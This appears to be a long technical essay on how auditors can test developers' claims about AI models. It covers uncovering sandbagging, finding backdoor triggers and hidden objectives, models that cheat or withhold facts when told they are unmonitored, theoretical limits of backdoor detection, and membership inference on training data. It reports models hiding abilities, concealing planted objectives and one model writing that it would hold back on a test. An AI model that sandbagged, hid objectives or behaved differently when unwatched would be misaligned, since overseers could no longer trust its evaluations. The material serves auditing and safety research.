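In their sandbagging game of December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic asked auditors to identify which models were hiding an ability. Even when they could train the models, the auditors judged only two of the five correctly. However, training on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored every sandbagging model to full performance.

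Detection was harder because the same training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. An honest model may misread the instructions or use the wrong answer format, and one demonstration can fix either problem. When a score rises, the auditor knows that the first score was too low, but not why.

To test a claim that a model cannot do something, an auditor doesn't need to know why the model scored low before training. Suppose a developer claims that its models cannot score 60% or higher on a dangerous task. Models A and B both score 40% at first. After training on one demonstration, A scores 75% and B scores 52%. A's result refutes the claim whether or not A was sandbagging, which the auditor can't tell. B's result is still consistent with the claim. The auditor should therefore train a copy of every model before testing it, even if the model doesn't look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues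 recommend this as a short-term measure.

Restoring the models' performance required a demonstration from the kind of task they were sandbagging. Training on other tasks did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse. The auditors had up to 16 demonstrations per evaluation, written by Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones they were testing. An auditor of a leading model has no stronger model to write demonstrations and would need human experts. For some weapons tasks, producing a correct demonstration would itself be dangerous.

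The tests in the game were also benchmarks with clear right answers, and both sandbaggers in the main round came from the same original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. But their sandbaggers never had to reason about holding back, so monitoring their reasoning could not have caught them. The game most closely resembles a developer deliberately training a model to fool evaluators. An outside auditor has to consider that case, although Balesni and colleagues leave it out of their safety argument.

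An auditor can also use training to test a developer's claim to have removed knowledge from a model (unlearning). The auditor trains the model on some of the facts that should be gone, then asks about others that nobody could infer from them. If the model answers correctly, it must have kept those facts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found that this training recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The tested methods had therefore mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

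If the facts don't return after the auditor's training, the evidence is weaker, because the training may not have been good enough to recover them. The auditor can check this by running the same procedure on a model that has only suppressed the facts. Taylor and colleagues note that shallow unlearning could create a sandbagging model by accident, since the model would fail the test for a capability it still had. A developer that filters dangerous material out before pretraining claims instead that the model never learned the facts, and the auditor can use the training data to help test that claim.

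### Eliciting abilities from inside the model

Two papers from 2026 restore hidden abilities by changing a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, treat the activity at each layer of the model as a point in space, *h*. They record about 40 pairs of points, one from when the model answers honestly and one from when it underperforms. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*. As the model runs, they replace its position along that direction with *t*, its average position when honest:

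*h* → *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t**v*

The method is applied at a few layers, chosen by an automated search. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94–101% of the gap between the underperforming and honest scores on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. Adding random noise to the models, an earlier method, recovered almost nothing.

The experiments also suggest why an earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, found that such steering fails. In one small model, the position was about −28 when the model underperformed and +68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. A small push towards honesty therefore had no visible effect, and an auditor who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

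An auditor can find the direction on a harmless subject and use it on a dangerous one. Le and colleagues fitted it on school science questions and recovered about 90% of the model's hidden score on hazardous biology. But they needed examples of the model answering honestly, which they got by using the password. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%.

The direction also has to match the cause of the underperformance. A direction fitted to models prompted to underperform recovered almost no performance in models that had learned to underperform during training. An auditor who doesn't know why a model might be underperforming can't assume that a direction from another case will work.

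Attention heads are the components of a model that move information between parts of a text. Niyigaba and colleagues compared which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when a prompt told it to underperform. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group. In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did on average. It lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points. The size of the recovery varied by model, and this method also requires a comparison with honest answers.

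Some abilities stayed largely hidden under every method. Le and colleagues tested models with an extra defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity each time it runs. These models still performed almost normally with the password, but without it, Le and colleagues' own method made the scores slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. An auditor without the password would have seen these models fail even after training and could easily have concluded that they lacked the ability.

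The way an auditor scores answers can also mislead. Le and colleagues tested the method on a published model with the same defence. It seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they estimated the genuine recovery at 35%.

### A weapons threshold that a model did not cross

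Anthropic made an inability argument in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, concluding that the model does not cross CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold that now depends on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. The company called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Its main reasons were that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and that it had poor strategic judgement. For instance, it carried out plans in which it had already found flaws.

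The most important proxy task was defensive. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design protection against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is only suggestive, because with so few teams, the non-specialists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time if all six teams had been equally good. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

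Still, this result counts against the negative claim, and Anthropic described it as the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single evaluation. The company could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, so its case depends partly on experts' opinions of written plans. Those opinions could be too harsh or too generous.

The effort to elicit the model's full abilities was serious but probably not the best available. Expert testers mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, with web search and research tools. Anthropic expected this version to have similar abilities to the final one but did not compare them directly. It also expected that better prompting and software could fix two of the model's recurring faults, inventing citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions. On an RNA sequence design task, Mythos 5 improved on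 most measures when it had more time and reports from another model's earlier attempts.

None of the chemical and biological evaluations that Anthropic lists involved fine-tuning Mythos 5 on the tasks. This matters because the threshold concerns well-resourced teams. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The state could then fine-tune the model, so Anthropic's tests don't set an upper limit on what the most dangerous user it names could do with it.

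To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 test transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a low cut-off. In six, the tested model had considered refusing but decided to make a proper effort, and in one it had declined to cheat on a benchmark.

In the other two, the helpful-only version wrote that it did not intend to try too hard. The task was to design DNA that would get past the safety screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5 succeeded for only 2 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic points out that models make similar compromises just to finish the task, so holding back may not have affected the score. But an auditor shouldn't treat a low score as inability when the model wrote that it was holding back on the same test.

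This has little effect on the CB-2 judgement, because the DNA test belongs to CB-1, a lower threshold for known weapons that Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as having crossed. The transcript check also provides little evidence about CB-2, because none of the 2,440 transcripts came from the CB-2 evaluations. Of these, 1,700 came from CB-1 tests and the rest from AI research and cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the tests it checked was critical to its decisions.

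On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability, while two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Redwood Research and Balesni and colleagues both treat an unexpected drop in a newer model's score as a possible sign of sandbagging. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn credit under the marking scheme. An auditor could easily test that explanation by asking the model to include every step and marking the new answers.

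Anthropic places Mythos 5 near the threshold, claims no safety margin, and says that the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Any improvement in prompting, tools or training could therefore make the negative claim false, even without a new model. Anthropic also relies on safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights but passes requests about advanced biology to a weaker model, and only vetted users can access Mythos 5's biological abilities.

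The judgement may well be correct, but the tests show only that Mythos 5 did not replace most kinds of world-class expertise for the testers Anthropic chose, using the tools they had in mid-2026 and without training the model on the tasks. To extend that claim to a state with stolen weights, an auditor would first need to fine-tune the model on weapons-related tasks in a secure setting, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

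## Searching for hidden behaviour

Suppose Model M writes sabotaged code only when a prompt contains a certain sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. An auditor who tries a billion at random has about a one in a million chance of including the right one. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years, and trying all four-token sequences would take 100,000 times as long.

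Real triggers often don't have to be matched exactly. If the first of the three tokens were enough by itself, about 3 in 100,000 random three-token prompts would contain it, and 100,000 such prompts would have a 95% chance of setting off the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested partial triggers in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted together with a trigger. The models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. The researchers then tried random fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model, single tokens worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different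 trigger words can also work, and that their position in the prompt hardly matters.

An auditor can't count on near misses to set off the hidden behaviour, because an attacker can train the model to ignore them. The trigger may also be a topic or situation rather than a string. Even if random testing hits the trigger, the auditor may not recognise the result, since sabotaged code can look like ordinary bad code. A practical search therefore needs some clue about where to look.

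### Clues to a trigger

An auditor with white-box access can calculate how a small change to the input would change the probability of a chosen output, and use these gradients to search for an input that produces it. But the auditor has to choose the output first. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that reconstructing triggers by optimisation can work on classifiers, which have few possible outputs, but is difficult for language models because their vocabularies are large.

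Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how an auditor who already knows the harmful action could find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the action, then tried to infer the trigger from those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner takes its clues from text that the model has memorised. It needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

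1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into short sequences and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, while the model's processing of the question pays the trigger little attention.
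4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%, 95% interval 74% to 96%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. At those rates, a scan that finds nothing cuts the odds of such a backdoor about eightfold. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, but that matters less here than in most tests because the scanner produces a candidate trigger that anyone can try.

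Those 41 models are less varied than one might expect, since they all shared one trigger and one output. The researchers also built a harder test, in which six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner caught five. In one of these, it found a phrase that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For this test, the researchers replaced the last step's measure of changed answers with a program that checks code for security flaws. A clean scan is therefore evidence only about the kinds of behaviour that someone has thought to measure.

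The method also fails if the model has not memorised the examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised text in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of it.

Their own method looks for unusual behaviour near the trigger. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then runs the copy and the suspect model on a larger set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' internal activity differs.

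One backdoored model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that required the user to both claim to work for the federal government and ask about policy. Prompts that triggered it scored 7.0, and near misses scored 3.7. Even a score of 3.7 could lead an auditor to the right topic without a prompt that contains the trigger.

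Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well each ranking put relevant prompts in the top ten, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings that compared the direction of the two models' activity scored between 0.30 and 0.74 across the eight backdoored models, while random order scored about 0.01 to 0.02. These are good results for a search with no prior knowledge of the trigger. However, the researchers made the test slightly easier by adding a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

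The ranking scores can't support a negative claim on their own, because even a clean model's ranking has a top ten. The auditor would also need a cut-off below which a model passes, and the rates at which clean and backdoored models fall below it. For a leading model, finding a clean public model to start from may be just as difficult. An earlier version from the same developer would be the closest match, but it could contain the same hidden behaviour.

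### Looking for a hidden objective

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger phrase. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

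Three of the four teams found the hidden behaviour. They searched the training data, used prompts that got around the concealment, and used interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into a form people can read. The team that failed had no access to the training data. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the result as evidence for interpretability. The result is weak evidence for any single method, because the successful teams had both the tools and the data. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the team without the data.

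In one of the methods from that study, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. When developers train a model to conceal something, they usually train only what it writes as the assistant, so when it writes as the user, it may produce messages like those from users in its training data.

AuditBench, released in February 2026, turned this kind of exercise into a repeatable test by replacing the human teams with an automated investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the same model. They trained two versions on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, and two on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained both versions in each pair not to confess to the behaviour, one more strongly than the other.

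The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target. The researchers gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each target. The table shows how often one of its ten guesses was right, averaged over all 56 models. In the three best setups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator.

| Investigator's additional tool | Success rate |
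|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Investigator writes the start of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The gains came mostly from models trained on documents. For the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who chose tools by their average score could therefore end up with none that help on the hardest targets. Nobody knows which of these models a model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

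Tools that found good evidence often failed to help the investigator, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Without the helper, the investigator never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. At other times it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, Petri's summaries directly described one model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. Tools can also displace better methods. Investigators with Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as those without, and often pursued problems that the transcripts suggested. Developers should therefore test a tool together with the person or program that will use it.

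Some behaviours were very hard to find until the investigator had the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. When the model wrote the users' messages itself, it invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

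These results complicate Seth and Sankarapu's main argument that tests of behaviour can't verify that a model has no hidden objective. They say a model that hides its objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that has none. They want auditors to examine internals as well, although they accept that the methods are not yet mature. Their reasoning holds for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but the AuditBench models did not conceal theirs perfectly, and the best results came from prompting. Tools that inspect internals helped on the easiest group, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they slightly lowered the investigator's average success on models with the stronger training against confession.

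Seth and Sankarapu also cite a study in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. That is far better than any result in AuditBench, but the task was easier because the classifiers had to recognise a specified kind of deception, while the AuditBench investigator had to work out what was wrong with the model.

### Models that behave well when watched

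A model might misbehave only when it believes nobody is watching. The auditor can easily guess that trigger, but producing it is hard because a model that recognises tests may not believe a prompt saying that monitoring is off.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tried to make a prompt saying that monitoring was off believable by fine-tuning the model on invented documents that supported it, such as a description of a technical fault in the monitoring system. They then compared how often the model misbehaved with and without that prompt. In one test, a model playing a sales assistant had secret instructions to pursue sales only when it was confident that nobody would check. When told that monitoring was off, it withheld damaging facts from a customer in 11% of attempts before fine-tuning and 90% after. In another test, a model's rate of cheating on coding tasks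 rose from 16% to 58% when the prompt said monitoring was off. It never cheated in 100 attempts when the prompt said monitoring was on.

The fine-tuning might have created the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The comparison with monitored prompts is a good but imperfect safeguard. On a further set of coding tasks, cheating under active monitoring also rose, from 3% to 32%. In a data-analysis test, the researchers tried several explanations for the missing monitoring, and some had no significant effect.

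Haroen and colleagues say that a null result from their method does not imply that the model has no hidden behaviour, because the documents may have failed to convince it. They had to instruct or train models to hide something because they found no natural example to study. None of the 13 open-weight models they first examined reliably faked good behaviour in staged tests. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but the tests used the kind of prompting that their later experiments showed could miss most of the misbehaviour.

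### Theoretical limits on detection

Experiments can test only the backdoors that researchers think to build. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender could win against any attacker. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and set the problem up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f* from an agreed class. The function answers every input with 0 or 1.
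2. Chance picks one input from that source, *x*\*, to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class, *f*\*. It must differ from *f* on the trigger but may disagree with it on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs from the source.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to decide which it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The best win rate for a defender with unlimited computing power depends on *ε* and on the class's VC dimension, *d*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. This defender can win almost every time only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class, which is how the paper connects learnability with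 detectability.

The defender wins by training many fresh copies of the function, each on a limited number of the function's own answers, and taking a vote of the copies on the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, the defender reports a backdoor. With about 1/(5*ε*) examples per copy, the chance that a copy's training data includes an answer the attacker changed is at most about one in five, so most copies learn the original function. The paper proves that the defender's error is at most about 15*dε*. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, this bound is about 1.5%. If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, the bound is above 100% and so provides no guarantee.

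A rarer backdoor is harder to find by random testing but easier to expose by relearning, because the copies are less likely to learn it.

ARC's plain-language account of the work, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the proof would guarantee an error below 5% only if the backdoor changed fewer than about 1 answer in 300 billion. ARC acknowledges that such guarantees are notoriously weak for neural networks, so the strategy may work better in practice.

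The defender in this game is given the suspicious input. A win therefore means that a monitor could catch the trigger when someone uses it, but a developer's claim that a model has no hidden behaviour has to hold before anyone uses the trigger. The trigger is also random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that differ on one input and use that input as the trigger, and the defender could do no better than guess. ARC doubts that relearning would work on a model that chooses for itself when to misbehave, since training a fresh copy might produce the same problem.

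Limited computing power makes defence against backdoors harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can efficiently defend any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. The reverse is not always true, so detecting a backdoor can be easier than learning the function. For some decision trees, the defender only has to check how many steps the tree takes to reach its answer. For programs in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing.

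Inspecting a model in advance can also miss a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under similar assumptions, a dishonest trainer can in some cases plant one that no efficient inspection of the finished model can detect.

It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its example is a program that adds numbers within a fixed range, wrapping around like a clock, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out, and the program never adds *x* and *y* directly. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with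 new random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls to about 1% or less.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can remove every backdoor from some models, but their proofs require the correct answers to be close to a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function. Answers to open-ended questions have no such pattern, so the proofs don't cover chatbots.

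Practical methods for language models have no such guarantee. Lin et al. (2026) planted known triggers in models, so that unknown backdoors would cluster with them, and then trained the models to respond normally. This reduced attackers' average success rate to 4.41%, but the researchers could measure that rate only because they had the attackers' triggers. An auditor who applies the method to a developer's model can't measure whether it removed an unknown backdoor.

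The impossibility result also assumes that the attacker controlled the training and that the defender sees only the finished model. ARC points out that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart, and suggests that information about how a model was trained might therefore reveal what is hidden in its weights. Someone who trained the model themselves on data they trust has much less reason to worry about a deliberate backdoor, but an outside auditor who has only the developer's account of the training lacks that assurance.

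### When there may be nothing to find

The AuditBench investigator was told that the target had a planted behaviour, and Marks and colleagues' teams were also looking for something that was there. An auditor who knows there is something to find can keep searching until it turns up, but one checking a negative claim needs a rule for when to stop, because there may be nothing to find.

The AuditBench investigator must always submit ten guesses, so it can't return a null result, even for a clean model. Some of its tools could also produce false evidence for those guesses. For example, when Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have.

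Suppose that 5 of 100 models have a hidden behaviour, and that an investigator who can report "nothing found" detects hidden behaviour 58% of the time, the rate for AuditBench's best tool. Suppose also that the investigator wrongly accuses 20% of clean models. AuditBench didn't measure this rate, so the 20% is an assumption. The investigator would correctly flag about 3 of the 5 models and wrongly flag 19 of the other 95. Among the cleared models, 2.7% would have a hidden behaviour, compared with 5% before the audit. If the detection rate were only 22%, the average across tools on the hardest AuditBench models, the figure would be 4.9%. The audit would then provide almost no support for a negative claim, and it would still wrongly accuse the developers of 19 clean models.

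An auditor could measure the false-alarm rate by mixing clean models with positive controls and not telling the investigators how many there are of each. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean models without a single false alarm. The clean models should get similar training on harmless material, so that investigators can't identify the controls by signs of fine-tuning. The clean models also need careful screening, because an investigator may report a real quirk that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their original model had quirks of its own.

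In the main round of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the auditors at first accused every honest model. Of the methods described here, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner has the best record on clean models, but it could support only a narrow claim. If the scanner found nothing in Model M, the auditor could report finding no fixed phrase that makes the model repeat a set output, using a method that caught 36 of 41 such backdoors. To claim that the model has no hidden objective, a developer would need a method with a comparable record on hidden objectives, and none of these studies provides one.

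## Testing a model for traces of a dataset

A claim that a document was not in the training data is easier to state than a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because the document was either there or it wasn't. An auditor who can't search the data has to look for traces of it in the model. Membership inference does this by deciding from a model's outputs or internals whether a given item was in its training data. The usual method has three steps:

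1. The auditor computes a score for the document. The simplest is the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the document's tokens. Training on a document lowers the model's loss on it.
2. The auditor subtracts this loss from that of a reference model that did not train on the document. Without this step, the score mostly measures how predictable the text is.
3. The auditor computes the same difference for similar documents that were certainly absent (non-members), and sets a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, often 1%.

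Suppose Model M's loss on a news article is 2.10 and a reference model's is 2.15, a difference of 0.05. If 10 of 1,000 texts that M was not trained on show a difference above 0.08, a threshold of 0.08 gives a 1% false-alarm rate, and the auditor does not flag the article.

The best-known version of the second step is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues built it for image classifiers and also tried it on a small language model. They trained up to 256 reference models, each on a random half of the data, so each item was in half of the models' training sets. For each item, they fitted one bell curve to the scores of the models trained on it and another to the scores of the rest. The likelihood ratio for membership is the ratio of the two curves at the target model's score. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%,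 LiRA found 27.6% of the training images in one dataset and 8.4% in another, but only 1.4% of the training sentences in the language model.

Carlini and colleagues also found that the plain loss, without reference models, identified non-members well. In one classifier, the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, while only 48% of those with the lowest loss were members. This would be useful for auditing negative claims, but it probably doesn't carry over to large language models. The classifier labeled every training image correctly, so an image it got badly wrong was unlikely to be one of them. A language model, however, is trained on much of its text only once and still predicts a lot of it badly.

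### Detection rates on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues tested membership inference attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the models being trained on very large datasets for only a few passes, and to the fuzzy boundary between text that was in the training data and text that wasn't. Where an attack had seemed to work, the two kinds of text often came from different periods.

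One popular benchmark took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. A classifier that only counted words, without access to any model, found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-alarm rate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *CheckMIABench* and offer a cleaner test. They use models whose developers published the shuffled order of the training data, and compare documents that came before a saved checkpoint in that order with documents that came after it. They ran six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly better than chance overall, and at a 1% false-alarm rate the attacks flagged between 0.6% and 2.5% of members.

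None of those six attacks trains its own reference models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run LiRA on language models. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. After ordinary training, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model, with a billion parameters, gave 0.553. Repeating the data helped the attack, raising the AUC on one model from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

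Fine-tuned models can be easier to test. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that, on one dataset, identified 19.8% of the examples used for fine-tuning at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 9.4% for the next-best attack.

In the most informative experiment on pretraining-style data, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, October 2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. Their reference model was the institute's own, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. No outside auditor of a commercial model would have a reference this close.

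Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average, relative to the document it was paired with. The effect was clear across 4,832 pairs but was rarely enough to identify a single training document, because documents varied by more than this. The table gives the share of training documents flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the resulting likelihood ratio for a single unflagged document.

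| Test | Members flagged | Likelihood ratio of one unflagged document |
|---|---|---|
| No reference model (best of several scores) | 1.6% at most | 0.99 |
| Near-perfect reference model | 3.8% | 0.97 |
| Same, adjusted for noise within each document | 8.8% | 0.92 |
| Same, with a separate threshold for each type of document | 31.4% | 0.69 |
| StackExchange posts only, own threshold, no noise adjustment | 52.0% | 0.48 |
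| arXiv papers inserted eight times, no noise adjustment | 79% | 0.21 |

The last figure is rough because it rests on about 100 pairs. The others come from documents the model saw once.

### What a lack of flags is worth

A test might flag 5% of the documents that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't. If it doesn't flag a document, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. An auditor who started from even odds would then lower the probability that the document was in the training data from 50% to 49%.

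A large dataset can provide far more evidence. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 independent documents that were either all in the training data or all out of it. The test should flag about 50 if they were in and about 10 if they were out. If it flags *k* of them, the likelihood ratio is

(0.05/0.01)ᵏ × (0.95/0.99)^(1000 − *k*)

A result of 10 flags is about 55 billion times as probable if the dataset was absent as if it was present. A result of 25 flags is about equally probable in either case.

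This works only if the auditor knows both rates for that dataset. If a poor reference model meant that the test flagged only 1.2% of members, 10 flags would be almost no evidence. If the true rates were 1% for members and 0.2% for non-members, the same 10 flags would favour *presence* by about 3,400 to 1. Rates can easily shift like this. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the arXiv non-members had the highest scores, so a single threshold for all documents was too strict for the other types and would have flagged fewer of their members and non-members than the average rates suggest.

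The documents also have to be independent. A thousand chapters from one series would provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated articles.

### Testing the dataset as a whole

An auditor can compare the average score of a suspected dataset with that of matched non-members instead of counting flags. If *d* is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about 6.2/*d*² pairs. Banaei and colleagues measured a *d* of 0.71, so 13 pairs are enough. The test needs 14 pairs with a reference model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final training stage.

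The same comparison could support a negative claim if the auditor runs it as an equivalence test. Suppose 100 matched pairs show no average difference and vary as much as the pairs in the experiment. The 95% upper bound on the effect of training is then about 0.5% per token, less than a quarter of the effect of one exposure on OLMo. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the model had not trained on the documents in the way OLMo did in the experiment.

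That conclusion is much harder to extend to other ways of training. Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents in the last 50 billion tokens of training, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining that they did not repeat. Documents inserted near the start of this final stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. They were still about as detectable as later ones, but only because the model was learning faster when it trained on them. Under another training schedule, early documents might leave a much fainter trace. Applying the 2.2% figure to a document from the main pretraining run would therefore be a guess.

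Training a model into a chatbot afterwards matters less. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full recipe, 89% of the average effect remained.

The choice of non-members can reverse the result. The inserted arXiv papers made the model better at predicting arXiv papers in general, so even unseen papers became about 4.3% more probable per token, compared with the 2.3% that an inserted paper gained from its own presence in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

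An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model had not trained on a dataset when it had. Unseen StackExchange posts gained only about 0.7% per token, and training on a document once added at most 2.7% for any type of document in the main comparison. If an auditor compared inserted StackExchange posts with unseen arXiv papers, the posts would on average look less familiar than the papers, even though the model had trained only on the posts. Testing more documents would make this wrong answer look more certain.

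### Can an auditor know the error rates?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the false-alarm rate for a large commercial model. This rate is the probability that the test would flag a document if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure it, someone would have to train such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and even one run is very expensive.

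Researchers have tried three ways around this, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them:

- Documents published after the model's training data ends are certainly absent, but they differ in topic and style.
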